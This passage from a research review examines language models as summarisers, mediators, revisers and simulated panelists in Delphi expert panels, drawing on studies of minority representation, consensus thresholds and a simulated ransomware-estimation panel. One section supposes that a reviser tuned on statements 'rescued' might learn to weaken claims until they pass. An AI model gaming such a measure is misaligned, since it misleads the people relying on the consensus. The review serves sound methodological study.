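*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) provides the most useful measurement for Delphi. The researchers collected Americans' written opinions on ten public questions, had 18 language models summarise them, and scored how well each summary represented each person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, they gathered 1,000 new opinions and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most people in the country. Every model represented people who said yes less well than the rest.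 The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI.

People who feel outnumbered don't necessarily have unusual reasons. The researchers therefore also used software to find opinions whose content was unlike that of others with the same stance or topic, such as one respondent's argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race. The minority identified by the software hardly overlapped with the self-declared minority. Most models represented these opinions less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random in the same proportions, the gap shrank to 0.001 or 0.002, so group size doesn't explain it.

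The result for unusual reasoning matters more to a Delphi panel, because experts have the most to learn from a reason that only one of them knows. Gaps of a few hundredths are substantial here, since the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in overall score, which averages representativeness with three other ratings. The largest minority gap was about as big as the difference between a leading model and a tiny one.

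The scores warrant caution because they come from another model, which the researchers trained on human ratings. Its correlation with those ratings is about 0.48, which is higher than for the general-purpose models they tried as judges but only moderate. If the model is poor at detecting unusual arguments that a summary does include, its scores would show a gap that isn't there, and the random comparison wouldn't expose the error. The researchers also measured these gaps in summaries of 1,000 opinions, which a single text can't all represent well. A summary for a panel of twenty has far more room for each opinion.

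The study scored only summaries written by models, so it doesn't show that a human facilitator would do better. Singh cites an experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which AI mediators were less likely than human ones to neglect minority views. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) compared a model's analysis of public opinion with reports by policy analysts. The model recovered many of the analysts' core themes, although the researchers had doubts about the reliability of its summaries. A Delphi panel also needs the rare themes, which a model could lose even if it recovers the core ones.

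Some models fail at a more basic level because their summaries hide disagreement. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) had five models summarise film reviews. In roughly 40% of cases, critics openly contradicted one another about some aspect of the film. Another model then scored each summary from 1 to 10 for how clearly it showed the disagreement. When the models had to reconcile the reviews themselves, GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen3-4B both scored 6.7, while the two LLaMA models scored 3.3 and 1.2. Size alone therefore doesn't predict which models will hide disagreement.

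Aghaebe and colleagues then reconciled the reviews by calculation, so the language model only had to put the result into prose. They converted each review into a list of verdicts, such as "good script, poor pacing", and calculated the set of verdicts that conflicted least with all of the lists. With this method, the LLaMA models scored 6.8 and 6.4, about level with the two Qwen models, but GPT-5 fell from 6.7 to 5.1. A Delphi facilitator could use the method to summarize panelists' positions but not their reasons, because a list of verdicts records that a critic disliked the pacing and leaves out why. In Rowe and Wright's experiment, reasons were the part of the feedback that helped forecasters most.

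A summary can also acknowledge a dispute and still make one side look weak. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) maps which arguments in a debate support or attack each proposal, and checks which of them survive. For one proposal, the summary by Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, kept three supporting arguments and reduced the opposition to one, while the summary by the larger Sonnet kept considerably more of the opposition. The researchers chose this proposal because the summaries differed most on it, so it shows how lopsided a summary can get but not how often that happens. In longer documents, including legal opinions, *ARC* (2025) found that every model it tested left out some important arguments. Its researchers concluded that the central challenge, beyond invented content, is covering everything that matters.

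Better prompts help to some extent. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, made opinion summaries fairer by framing the prompt in terms of frequencies, especially with larger models. But fairness here means giving each view its proportional share of the summary. In a 200-word summary of a twenty-person panel, one panelist's share is ten words, which is enough to mention a grid connection but not to explain why it takes seven years. A proportional summary can therefore leave the panel unable to assess its most informative reason.

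Proportions also don't capture the effect of wording. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political bias in news summaries, applies five measures of fairness and acknowledges that none can detect slanted wording. Those measures would score "one panelist reports that depots wait years for a connection" the same as "one panelist worries that depots wait years for a connection," although only the first presents the wait as a fact.

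Asking the panelists whether they like the summary doesn't solve this. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes this point about the Habermas Machine, in which a language model drafts a group statement, participants rate it and the model revises it. High ratings show that the model can find wording that people with different views accept, but not whether those people considered one another's arguments. The objection is stronger for a Delphi panel, because its members would be rating a summary of forms they have never seen.

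Nearly all of these studies examine one summary at a time, while a Delphi panel feeds each summary into the next round. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) followed individual claims through several rounds. Groups of five simulated participants, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, discussed 40 short news items under different procedures, including a basic Delphi with a model as moderator. In the procedures that repeatedly pooled everyone's contributions, the number of distinct claims fell at every stage, by 35% in total over four stages. When participants passed their notes along a chain, the number rose at first and stayed above its starting level.

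Most of this loss of claims may come from pooling alone rather than from the summary writer discarding them. Participants may take up what they have just read and drop what they had before. The nominal group technique, which has members share their ideas directly, averaged 10.4 distinct claims in its basic form, compared with 10.9 for Delphi. Jiang and colleagues counted claims in the participants' output, so their figures can't separate claims that the moderator left out from claims that the participants abandoned.

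### A panel with a model in every role

Following a single reason from the form to the summary and on to the next answer requires a panel that keeps complete records. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) built such a panel in *Scalable Delphi*, where language models do everything except pose the question. The panel estimates quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as the chance that a cyberattack succeeds.

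Each simulated panelist receives a prompt containing a description of the Delphi process, a persona and instructions to give an estimate, a plausible range and a rationale. A second prompt contains the question and the evidence. In round 1, the panelists answer independently. Another instance of the model, which Lorenz and Fritz call the mediator, then reads the anonymous estimates and rationales and writes the round summary. Its instructions are to describe the spread, the agreement and the disagreement neutrally, without recommending a value. In round 2, each panelist reads the summary and revises or confirms its estimate, with a brief justification. The panel's answer is the mean or median of the estimates from the last round, depending on the quantity being estimated.

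The scheme fits the notation of the first section almost exactly:

x(j, r) = M(Q, E, π(j), F(r − 1))

Here M is the language model and π(j) is the persona of panelist j. Together they take the place of the function h.

Lorenz and Fritz note that a human Delphi with three rounds typically takes three to four months. Their rerun of a human study on ransomware with Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, took about 11 minutes and cost $76. The estimates also closely tracked known results in tests on published benchmarks, but those tests used a single round without feedback, so they provide no evidence about the mediator.

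### The ransom item

In the ransomware study, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had asked human experts how much harm attackers could do with help from AI systems of five increasing levels of ability. For one item, the experts had to estimate the size of the ransom when attackers had AI assistance. Their worksheet included the figures that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average.

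A panelist could start from $550,000, the average among victims who pay, or from $165,000 (30% of that), the average over all successful attacks when victims who refuse count as zero. The human experts used the first figure, and Lorenz and Fritz treat it as the intended reading. But $165,000 was a reasonable starting point, because the question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks.

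Lorenz and Fritz ran the item with two panels, one of five Opus 4.1 panelists and one of five panelists using OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each panel, four panelists started from $165,000 and one from $550,000. The table gives the Opus panel's first-round estimates for the lowest level of AI assistance. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Opus panelist | Starting figure | Round 1 estimate | Increase |
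|---|---|---|---|
| A | $550,000 | $575,000 | 4.5% |
| B | $165,000 | $175,000 | 6.1% |
| C | $165,000 | $180,000 | 9.1% |
| D | $165,000 | $170,000 | 3.0% |
| E | $165,000 | $170,000 | 3.0% |

Panelist B never stated its starting figure, so the one shown here is inferred from its estimate. If that inference is right, the five panelists largely agreed about the effect of AI assistance, which the exercise was meant to estimate. Their estimates of the increase in ransoms ranged from 3% to 9%, and panelist A's 4.5% was the median.

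The mediator's summary did not show this. It gave a minimum of $170,000, a mean of $254,000 and a maximum of $575,000, and added that one expert "estimates notably higher". Panelist A then cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, writing that it was "an outlier on the high side for ransom" and should "moderate downward".

In the formula from the previous section, with the mean as F, this is a weight of 0.93, or almost complete deference. The new estimate also fits neither reading. As an average among victims who pay, $275,000 is half the figure on the worksheet, and as an average over all attacks it is two thirds too high. Yet it would look like progress in a report on convergence, because the gap between the highest and lowest estimates would have fallen from $405,000 to $105,000 even if the other four had kept theirs.

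The GPT-5.1 panel is a close comparison because its mean was also $254,000, from estimates of $560,000, $180,000, $180,000, $171,000 and $180,000. In this panel, the panelist that estimated $560,000 kept its interpretation of the question. It correctly wrote that the lower figures probably reflected "different framings (some mixing ransom size with payment probability)".

One difference between the panels was in their rationales. GPT-5.1's panelist B had written out its arithmetic, including the 30% payment rate and the $550,000, so the mediator had an explanation to pass on. However, panelist A may not have needed it, because it had already identified the ambiguity in its own round 1 reasoning. The models themselves also differ, and one item isn't enough to separate these causes.

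### Where the fault lay

The problem came mostly from the question's wording. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the item and stated that the amount was conditional on payment, all five Opus panelists gave between $560,000 and $580,000 in the first round, before any summary existed. A facilitator might have found the problem earlier by testing the wording on a few readers.

Lorenz and Fritz could recover the Opus panelists' starting figures from the reasoning traces, the working text that a model produces before its answer. Panelist C's trace contains the calculation "$550k ransom (with 30% payment rate = $165k expected)". The written rationales contain no such calculation and mention "slightly better data identification" and "modest increases", which fit either reading. The mediator received only the estimates and the rationales, so it had no written disagreement to report. A more careful summary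 of the same material might not have preserved panelist A's reading.

The summary still made things worse. Its mean of $254,000 was $74,000 above the nearest of the four low estimates and $321,000 below the high one, so it was close to no one's estimate. The median, $175,000, would at least have been one panelist's answer, though it might have pulled panelist A down even further. More seriously, the summary described the gap as one expert being notably high. Four estimates within $10,000 of one another and a fifth more than three times as large look more like answers to different questions than a difference of opinion. The mediator could have pointed this out without knowing the cause.

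The model did, however, follow its instructions. The part of the summary that Lorenz and Fritz quote contains no false statements, slanted language or recommendations. An instruction to be neutral rules out advocacy, but it doesn't specify which average to report or how to describe someone who disagrees with the rest. The facilitator in *DelphAI*, a hobbyist's simulation of a Delphi panel, is also supposed to represent every view in a balanced and nonjudgmental way, and the same summary could meet that standard.

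Panelist A is also partly at fault, because it gave its position in the group as its only reason for changing. Its round 1 reasoning had mentioned the payment rate, which it could have used to explain the gap. This is the normative influence that Rowe and Wright describe.

### The summary that would have helped

Even with such thin rationales, the mediator could have written something like this:

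> Four estimates are between $170,000 and $180,000, and one is $575,000. The rationales describe similar, modest effects of AI assistance and do not explain the gap. Panelists may be estimating different quantities. Before you revise, please state exactly what your figure measures and which worksheet number you started from. Being far from the other estimates is not in itself a reason to change yours.

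This version reports every estimate, avoids the word "outlier" and includes a request for the missing information. A mediator that also had the worksheet could point out that $175,000 is 30% of $575,000, to the nearest percentage point, and that 30% is the payment rate on the sheet. It should put this to the panel as a question, because the link would be its own inference and not something a panelist had written.

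The panel would also need another round. Lorenz and Fritz's procedure ends after the second round, so panelists would submit their clarifications with their final estimates, too late for the others to read them.

The extra round would have been unnecessary if each panelist had stated the quantity they were estimating, the figure they started from, and the size of their adjustment with a reason. Panelist A could have written, "I estimated the average among victims who pay. I started from the worksheet's figure of $550,000 and added 4.5% because AI helps attackers find more valuable data." Panelist D could have written, "I estimated the average over all successful attacks, counting non-payers as zero. I started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, and added 3% because AI helps attackers find more valuable data." These rationales take no more expertise to write than the originals, and a facilitator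 can ask for them with three boxes on the form.

From rationales like these, the mediator could have written a summary that settled the matter:

> Panelists agree that AI assistance at this level would raise ransoms by a small amount, between 3% and 9%. Their estimates differ because they refer to different quantities. One panelist estimated the average among victims who pay, starting from $550,000. Four estimated the average over all successful attacks, starting from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000. The facilitator will confirm which quantity the study needs before you revise.

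It recommends no value, so it satisfies the original instructions, and it doesn't favour the majority. If the facilitator decided that the study needs the average over all attacks after all, panelist A would have a good reason to change its answer to about $172,000 instead of $275,000.

### What carries over to people

The panelists and the mediator in the ransom item were all language models. The case shows how a panel can lose a correct minority reading when nobody writes the reading down, the summary gives only the answer's distance from the others, and the panelist who gave that answer defers. It does not show how often people would defer in the same situation, or how far they would move.

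There are signs that the size would differ. According to Lorenz and Fritz, half of the Opus panelists' rationales in the ransomware study cited the panel's mean or its feedback, compared with 0.6% of the human experts'. The human experts' answers also drew closer together between rounds, so the experts may have been responding to the group without writing about it. But a human expert who found the question ambiguous could also have emailed the facilitator to ask what it meant.

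## Rewriting statements and declaring consensus

In the ransom item, the simulated panelists' disagreement disappeared once Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question. Rewording is also routine in panels that vote on statements, which are common in medicine. When too few panelists agree with a statement, the facilitator rewrites it and asks them to vote again. The result then depends on what the panelists believe, how the facilitator words the new statement, and how much agreement the facilitator requires. The facilitator's choices of wording and threshold are not part of the round summary, so a facilitator could send out a flawless summary and still shape the result.

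### Human and AI revision of the same statements

Nello, Tedone and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, tested whether a language model can do the rewriting. They recruited 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives and randomly assigned 25 to each of two arms. Both arms rated the same 28 statements about RNA medicines, which include the messenger RNA vaccines against covid-19. A statement passed if at least 75% of panelists chose "agree" or "strongly agree" on a five-point scale. Panelists knew that people would revise the statements in one arm and an AI system would help revise them in the other, but they didn't know which arm they were in.

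After round 1, human reviewers in the first arm read the comments, went back to the references and redrafted the failed statements. In the AI arm, one program searched the comments for references that panelists had suggested, another summarised the source documents, and a third retrieved relevant passages. A language model then received the original statement, the percentage of panelists who had agreed with it, the panel's comments and the evidence. It wrote a new version, a log of its changes and a list linking each edit to a comment or source. Two reviewers, who had helped develop the statements but were not panelists, checked the references, summaries and drafts, and could edit a draft or ask for another.

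| | Human arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in round 1 | 20 of 28 (71.4%) | 13 of 28 (46.4%) |
| Failed in round 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Passed in round 2 | 26 of 28 (92.9%) | 24 of 28 (85.7%) |
| Failed in round 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rise in pass rate | 21.4 points | 39.3 points |
| Net gain per failed statement | 6 of 8 (75%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |

The last row is calculated from the counts above it. Those counts come from the paper's results table because the abstract doesn't match it. The abstract reports that two to three statements remained below the threshold, but the table lists four in the AI arm.

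By Nello and colleagues' counts, the AI arm rescued a slightly smaller proportion of its failed statements (11 of 15, or 73%) than the human arm did (6 of 8, or 75%), although they conclude that the AI system rescued a greater proportion. As they point out, the AI arm's pass rate rose further because more of its statements had failed to begin with. The human arm's pass rate could not have risen by more than 28.6 percentage points, even if all eight of its failed statements had passed.

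### Why similar rates don't show equal skill

Before any revision, the two panels rated identical text, and one passed seven more statements than the other, with an average rating of 4.24 compared with 3.90. After revision, the difference was two statements. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that two groups of 25 will be equally critical, and here the make-up of the panels mattered more than any difference the study could detect between the revisers.

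The revisers also worked on different sets of statements. The AI arm had fifteen that failed with a strict panel, and the other arm had eight that failed with a lenient one. Those eight may have been harder to repair, which would have favoured the AI arm, but the AI arm's revisions then had to satisfy the stricter panel. A fairer comparison would use only the statements that failed in both arms, or show both revised versions to a single panel.

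Some failed statements would probably have passed a second vote without any revision. Suppose that each of 25 panelists has an 80% chance of agreeing with a statement each time they vote. If the statement needs 19 votes, it will fail by chance about 22% of the time and pass the other 78%. Out of 28 such statements, about six would fail the first vote, and about five of those would pass a second vote on the same wording. This is regression to the mean, in which items selected because they scored badly once tend to score better the next time.

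The example exaggerates the effect, because experts don't vote at random. In the expert panel reported in *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), 87.8% of individual ratings stayed the same between the second and third rounds. But a statement just below the threshold needs only one or two more votes to reach consensus. Nello and colleagues could have measured the effect with a third arm that voted again on the original wording. Without that arm, nobody can tell how much of the gain in either arm came from revision.

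They also ran no inferential tests, explaining that both arms had rated the same statements. That would be a reason to use a test designed for paired data, but with so few statements, a test could have settled little. If one more statement had failed in the human arm, that arm's rescue rate would have dropped from 75% to 62.5%, below the AI arm's rate.

The safest reading is that AI-drafted revisions, once people had checked them, did about as well as human ones on the study's only measure. The abstract's claim that the system substantially reduced manual work has less support, because Nello and colleagues did not record how long reviewers spent in either arm.

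### Clarifying, claiming less and arguing

A revised statement may win more votes and pass because the new text is clearer, claims less, or argues for its claim, but the result alone doesn't show which. An invented statement about RNA medicines illustrates the three cases.

| Version | Text | Why a panelist might now agree |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Doctors should monitor patients for ten years after treatment. | |
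| Clearer | Doctors should see patients once a year for ten years after treatment. | They had thought "monitor" meant monthly blood tests. |
| Claims less | Doctors should consider monitoring patients after treatment. | They can accept this while still rejecting ten years. |
| Argues | Because some side effects may take years to appear, doctors should monitor patients for ten years after treatment. | The reason persuades them, or makes disagreement look careless. |

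Two of these changes can be identified from the text alone. If a revision only weakens the claim, anyone who accepts the original must also accept the revision, but someone could accept the revision and reject the original. If it only adds an argument, deleting the argument restores the original statement. Clarification is harder to identify because it depends on what panelists thought the original meant, and a facilitator may have to ask them. A single edit can also make more than one of these changes. For example, adding "in patients with heart disease" might clarify what the drafter meant and also weaken the claim by narrowing it.

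All three can be good revisions. The evidence may support only the narrower claim, and Dalkey and colleagues found that a relevant fact made panels more accurate. But each revision calls for a different report. If it clarified the statement, the panel may have agreed all along. If it narrowed the claim, the panel agreed to something weaker than the facilitator first proposed. If it added an argument, the panel agreed after reading evidence that the reviser had chosen. In the notation of the first section, that evidence belongs to E, but panelists receive it in Q, as part of the text they are voting on.

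Nello and colleagues designed their system to add evidence to statements as well as clarify them, and they suggest that both explain its success with statements far below the threshold. One such statement, on monitoring the safety of RNA medicines, went from 7 of 16 votes to 12. Weakening the claim could have produced the same increase. To check whether it did, readers need to compare the original and reworded statements, as they can in *Prevention and Management of Pediatric Sensitive Skin Conditions in India*, which published both for a human-run panel.

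Adding evidence to a statement can also reduce agreement with it. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, cite an experiment by Markmann and colleagues in which longer and more abstract statements led to more moderate ratings. On a five-point scale, a rating that moves from "agree" to the middle no longer counts as agreement.

### Three sentences beginning "However,"

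The AI-revised statements in the RNA study needed only four small edits. In one, a reviewer removed a short parenthesis that the model had added. In each of the other three, the reviewer deleted a sentence beginning "However," as unnecessary.

A sentence like that often contains an exception or a reason for doubt. Deleting exceptions would have made the statements broader, which may have cost votes, while deleting reasons for doubt may have won votes. The deleted sentences could also have been padding, since language models often add a balancing sentence that the subject doesn't need.

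To judge whether the deletions mattered, readers would need the three deleted sentences, the statements they came from, and the margins by which those statements passed or failed. Showing that a deletion changed the result would require randomly assigning half the panelists to vote on a version with the sentence and half on a version without it. With 25 panelists, this experiment could detect only a large effect.

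### When passing becomes the goal

Nello and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether AI-assisted revision could rescue a greater proportion of failed statements. The word "rescue" implies that failure is a fault in the statement, but sometimes a statement fails because the panel understood it and thought it was wrong. Failure was probably the right result for the six statements that still failed after round 2, which were mostly on contentious or speculative questions where evidence was limited and panelists disagreed.

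Counting rescued statements gives equal credit for clarifying a statement, adding an argument for it, and making it claim less. Claiming less is the most dependable of the three. Clarification helps only if panelists were confused, and an argument helps only if it is convincing, but almost any statement will pass if the reviser makes it vague enough. Nobody would vote against "Regulators should give appropriate attention to the safety of RNA medicines." If a developer chose prompts by the number of statements they rescued, or trained a model on that number, the resulting system might well be the one that weakened statements most consistently, even if nobody intended it. Nothing in the paper suggests that Nello and colleagues tuned their system this way, although the model's input did include how far each statement had fallen short of consensus.

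Human facilitators also reword statements to win more agreement, and some say so. In *Delphi consensus guidelines for the use of striatal dopaminergic imaging*, which reports on a panel about diagnosing a form of dementia, the researchers reopened an accepted statement only if someone had proposed a change that "might garner greater agreement". They went back to the old version if the new one fell short of the 80% threshold. This is reasonable if the aim is a guideline that most specialists will follow, but it excludes changes that would make a statement more precise and slightly less popular.

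Other panels revise with a narrower purpose. For *Assessing parent-child interaction with deaf and hard of hearing infants*, the researchers reviewed the wording of 41 statements that had not reached consensus, to make sure that ambiguity was not the reason. The education panel added concrete examples to its statements, and 2 of the 19 that still lacked consensus after round 2 then reached it. In the Indian skin panel, 3 of 10 reworded statements passed, and the researchers excluded the other 7.

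These rates are far below the 75% and 73% in the RNA study. The panels dealt with different subjects and defined consensus differently, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the revisions. Judging success by the number of rescues would still rank the Indian panel well below both RNA panels, even though doctors can learn from its seven exclusions which claims the experts would not endorse.

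It would help if independent readers, without knowing the votes, compared each statement's old and new wordings and judged whether the new one claims as much. The report could then separate statements that passed without being weakened from those that the reviser weakened before they passed.

### Thresholds and stopping rules

Schifano and Niederberger reviewed 287 health studies that used Delphi panels to seek consensus, published between January 2018 and April 2021. In 81% of them, consensus meant that a certain percentage of panelists agreed. The thresholds ranged from 40% to 100%, and the most common were 70% (87 studies), 80% (67) and 75% (49). The RNA statement on safety monitoring passed with exactly 75%, so it would have failed in any of the 67 studies that required 80%.

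Whoever sets a percentage threshold can also choose which answers count as agreement, and 12% of the studies did not make clear which answers counted. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment that applied the same 75% threshold to scales of three, five and nine points. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, but the scales also differed in how many points counted toward consensus.

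The labels also vary. Schifano and Niederberger mention one scheme in which 70% agreement is "high" consensus and another in which consensus starts at 75% and anything from 50% to just under 75% is majority agreement. A facilitator could correctly report a result of 72% as either "high" consensus or majority agreement, depending on the scheme.

This freedom is more troubling if the facilitator chooses the rule after seeing the votes. Researchers reported defining consensus in advance in 36% of the 287 studies and afterward in 3%; in the other 61%, they reported neither. In the panel for *Consensus on pre-operative total knee replacement education and prehabilitation recommendations*, the researchers set a provisional threshold of 70% and had an advisory group review it after the last round, in case important items had narrowly missed it. The group didn't change the threshold. The concern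 about near misses is sensible, but a group that can see which items a new threshold would admit can set it to admit the items it wants. Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018), in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*, warn that Delphi researchers who haven't published their plans beforehand can search their data for consensus and report it selectively.

The stopping rule offers similar freedom. In the review, 30% of studies stopped after a fixed number of rounds, 23% when they reached consensus and 9% when answers were stable, while 46% gave no clear rule. Some studies used more than one rule. Stopping at consensus is the riskiest of these, because a failed statement gets more chances to pass, while a statement that has passed once isn't voted on again.

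Suppose that each of 25 panelists has a 70% chance of agreeing with a statement, which is below a 75% threshold. It would still get the necessary 19 votes about 34% of the time. If the facilitator holds up to three votes and stops at the first pass, the chance that it passes is

1 − (1 − 0.34)³ ≈ 0.71

so a statement that should usually fail will usually pass. Real panelists repeat most of their ratings, which makes the effect smaller, but it still favours passing.

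One way to counter this is to vote again on the statements that passed. *Standardising infection control in CT intravenous contrast practice* reports a panel that voted on 19 statements in each of three rounds, including those that had already reached 75%. The researchers called a statement stable only if it kept consensus for two rounds in a row. They also told panelists which statements they had modified.

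Agreement can also rise when panelists leave. In studies whose panels did not grow, the final round had on average 19% fewer experts than the first. If 18 of 25 panelists support a statement, it has 72% support and fails. If two opponents then drop out, it has the support of 18 of 23, or 78%, and passes even though nobody changed their mind. Schifano and Niederberger cite other researchers who suspect that people with minority opinions may be the ones who leave.

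Announcing that a statement has reached consensus may lead more panelists to vote for it. In an experiment by Barrios and colleagues that the review describes, panelists were more likely to move toward the group if the feedback showed agreement above 75% than if it showed less. If a facilitator lowers the threshold for consensus and panelists hear about the result before another round, the change may therefore affect their votes as well as the statement's label.

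Readers usually can't reconstruct these decisions from the published reports. Although 93% of the studies reported giving panelists a group response or summary, 62% did not report how they analysed the written comments, which a reviser works from. Schifano and Niederberger also excluded 194 studies because it was unclear whether they were true Delphi panels or how they defined consensus, so reporting across the whole field is probably worse.

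In *Italian consensus on pediatric myopia*, the facilitators merged and reworded items over three rounds, sometimes combining one that had 80% agreement with another that had 75%. They report that they cannot give a level of agreement for each of the 53 final statements, or the round in which it was reached. The panelists then approved all 53 unanimously, which shows that they could accept the finished document but doesn't show how much they had disagreed about its parts.

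### Google's "conditional consensus"

Thresholds can also hide agreement. Suppose half a panel of coaches approves of lifting weights to the point of failure because they are thinking of advanced lifters, and the other half disapproves because they are thinking of beginners. Approval is 50%, which counts as no consensus, yet all the coaches might agree that the method suits advanced lifters and not beginners. As with the ransom item, the responses differ because the panelists are answering different questions.

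In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) of Google Research tried to keep such conditions in the result. They combined small panels of senior experts with a human facilitator and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model, and tested this approach in three phases.

In the first phase, Gemini answered items from six published sources of expert consensus, on subjects such as insomnia and concussion. It was instructed to use only public evidence that predated each source. The paper gives conflicting results. One passage reports full agreement with the experts on 38 of 40 items (95%), another reports 84% of 32, and the appendix lists 46 of 53 items as aligned (87%). All three figures are high, but Gemini may have learned the published conclusions in training, and instructions can't remove what it learned.

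The second phase partly avoided this problem by asking six sleep specialists to answer 20 insomnia questions afresh. Gemini was on the same side as the majority on 19. The exception was a question about a newer class of sleeping drugs, which Gemini endorsed without reservation while the specialists cited limits on prescribing and the lack of long-term data. Gemini never gave reasons based on experience or practicality, although the specialists often did.

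In the third phase, six senior experts rated 143 statements about endurance running, and another panel of six rated 159 about strength and mixed training. The experts had to give a written reason for every rating. Each study had only one round, so these were not Delphi panels in the usual sense, and Schifano and Niederberger's criteria would have excluded them. Speed and Metwally chose a single round to avoid dropouts and pressure to converge. This meant the group's median could not influence the experts' ratings, but the facilitator had to work out where the panel agreed from one set of answers.

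The facilitator sorted each item into one of four categories.

| Category | Rule | Strength items |
|---|---|---|
| Strong consensus | At least 75% on the same side, with shared reasons that apply generally | 60 |
| Conditional consensus | Varied ratings, but common reasons that specify when the statement holds | 94 |
| Operational consensus | 67–74% on the same side, with only minor reservations from the rest | 5 |
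| No consensus | Ratings and reasons that can't be reconciled | 0, by subtraction |

With six experts, reaching 75% takes five of them, and only four out of six, rounded up to 67%, falls within the range for operational consensus. The running panel reached one of the three kinds of consensus on 132 of its 143 items, or 92%. In the strength study, the three kinds account for all 159 items, although the paper also mentions a few that did not reach consensus.

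Most of the agreement in the strength study was conditional. Without the conditional category, the panel would have agreed on 65 of 159 items (41%), plus any of the 94 conditional items that would have passed an ordinary vote. One facilitator's reading of the experts' reasons therefore largely determines whether they agreed on nearly everything or on less than half.

There is a good case for the category. A coach can use "yes for advanced lifters, no for beginners" but can do little with "50% agreed". The category also protects minority reasons, because an expert who gives a low rating can add a condition to the result instead of being part of the 25% that a threshold ignores. Speed and Metwally argue that it avoids false consensus. Their rule is stricter than a percentage in this respect, because people who give the same rating for incompatible reasons do not count as agreeing.

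The facilitator risks adding a condition that the panelists never agreed on. Suppose three of six experts agree with the statement "Recreational runners should take a fixed rest day every week" and three disagree. If the supporters wrote that beginners need one and the opponents wrote that experienced runners don't, the facilitator can fairly report a conditional consensus. But if the supporters wrote that every runner needs a fixed day and the opponents wrote that nobody should plan rest by the calendar, the facilitator could still write, "A fixed rest day suits runners who benefit from structure." This sounds like a condition, but none of the six proposed it, and it doesn't specify which runners those are.

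The running panel disagreed about fixed rest days, and Speed and Metwally listed the subject among those without consensus. Their published guidance nevertheless includes a principle that decisions about rest days "must be deeply individualized", because "no single universal rule for rest day prescription achieved expert consensus". They disclose the lack of agreement, but they also describe the panel's disagreements as partly about structure versus flexibility, and individualized rest days favor flexibility. An expert who wanted a fixed day for everyone would probably have voted against the principle, but there was no second round in which to vote.

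Speed and Metwally acknowledge how much depends on the facilitator, whom they call "not a neutral intermediary". The facilitator developed the questionnaire with Gemini's help, asked experts to clarify their answers, coded their reasons, and decided when differing views could be reconciled. In their defence, Speed and Metwally say they fixed the coding categories beforehand, documented the facilitator's decisions, and followed the normal practice of using one lead. They also recommend testing the method with several facilitators. Without such a test, nobody knows whether a second facilitator would have found the same 94 conditional agreements.

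The decision about whose answers to count also affected the result. Eight less experienced practitioners completed the strength questionnaire, and Speed and Metwally say their qualifications would normally have admitted them to a Delphi panel. They gave the neutral rating 38% of the time, and 65% of their answers were on the same side as the senior experts'. Speed and Metwally had planned to analyse them separately, because they had less applied experience and the study was meant to compare the two groups. In that comparison, the less experienced group's reasons were often vague or contradictory. Keeping them out of the senior panel may have been right, but a panel of all fourteen would probably have agreed on less.

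Gemini answered the items as an independent respondent but did not decide which had reached consensus. Speed and Metwally found its answers useful as a baseline where the experts disagreed. In the running study, it chose the neutral rating much less often than the experts did and gave more definite answers about wearable devices and limits on long runs. Because its answers seldom sound unsure, a facilitator looking for common ground could give them too much weight.

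A later version could also have a model do the sorting. The model would have to decide whether six differently worded reasons contain the same condition, and the small model in Singh's thesis often got a similar task wrong. A second round could catch such errors if it asked panelists to vote on the condition itself. Speed and Metwally accept that another round may help where items are unclear or experts are less familiar with the subject, but a facilitator can misread the answers even when the question is clear and the panelists are experts.

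## Panels made of simulated experts

Speed and Metwally kept Gemini's answers separate from the experts' ratings. In a fully simulated panel, language models supply every answer that goes into the median. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, raises the possibility of using simulated panelists to replace or supplement human experts, because experts are scarce and expensive and few of them know both AI development and the field at risk.

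### How researchers build one

Whoever builds the panel first writes the personas. Lorenz and Fritz used five for their cybersecurity questions: a defensive security specialist, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst from the intelligence services and a compliance officer. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* drew its personas at random from lists of nationalities, educational backgrounds and fields of work. In both studies, each persona is a paragraph in the prompt, and the same model processes all of them.

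The panelists then answer separately, but they still share everything the model learned in training. Mediation and revision follow as in the ransom item, and ordinary software combines the final-round answers. Lorenz and Fritz use the mean for most quantities and the median where a few very large answers would distort the mean.

Lorenz and Fritz claim that a simulated panel, besides its low cost, is easier to examine and repeat. An analyst can remove a piece of evidence, reword the question or swap the model and see what changes. They reran a study of sea-level rise after adding observations made since 2018, which showed each ice sheet within about 0.2 millimetres of its earlier trend. The panel's median for the year 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that this change is the right size, but it shows how much a short block of evidence written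 by the facilitator can move such a panel.

*An LLM-based Delphi Study* claims that the bandwagon effect "can be considered negligible" because simulated panelists don't differ in strength of personality. The ransom item is a counterexample, because panelist A gave way to the group even though no strong personality was involved.

### Accuracy in a single round

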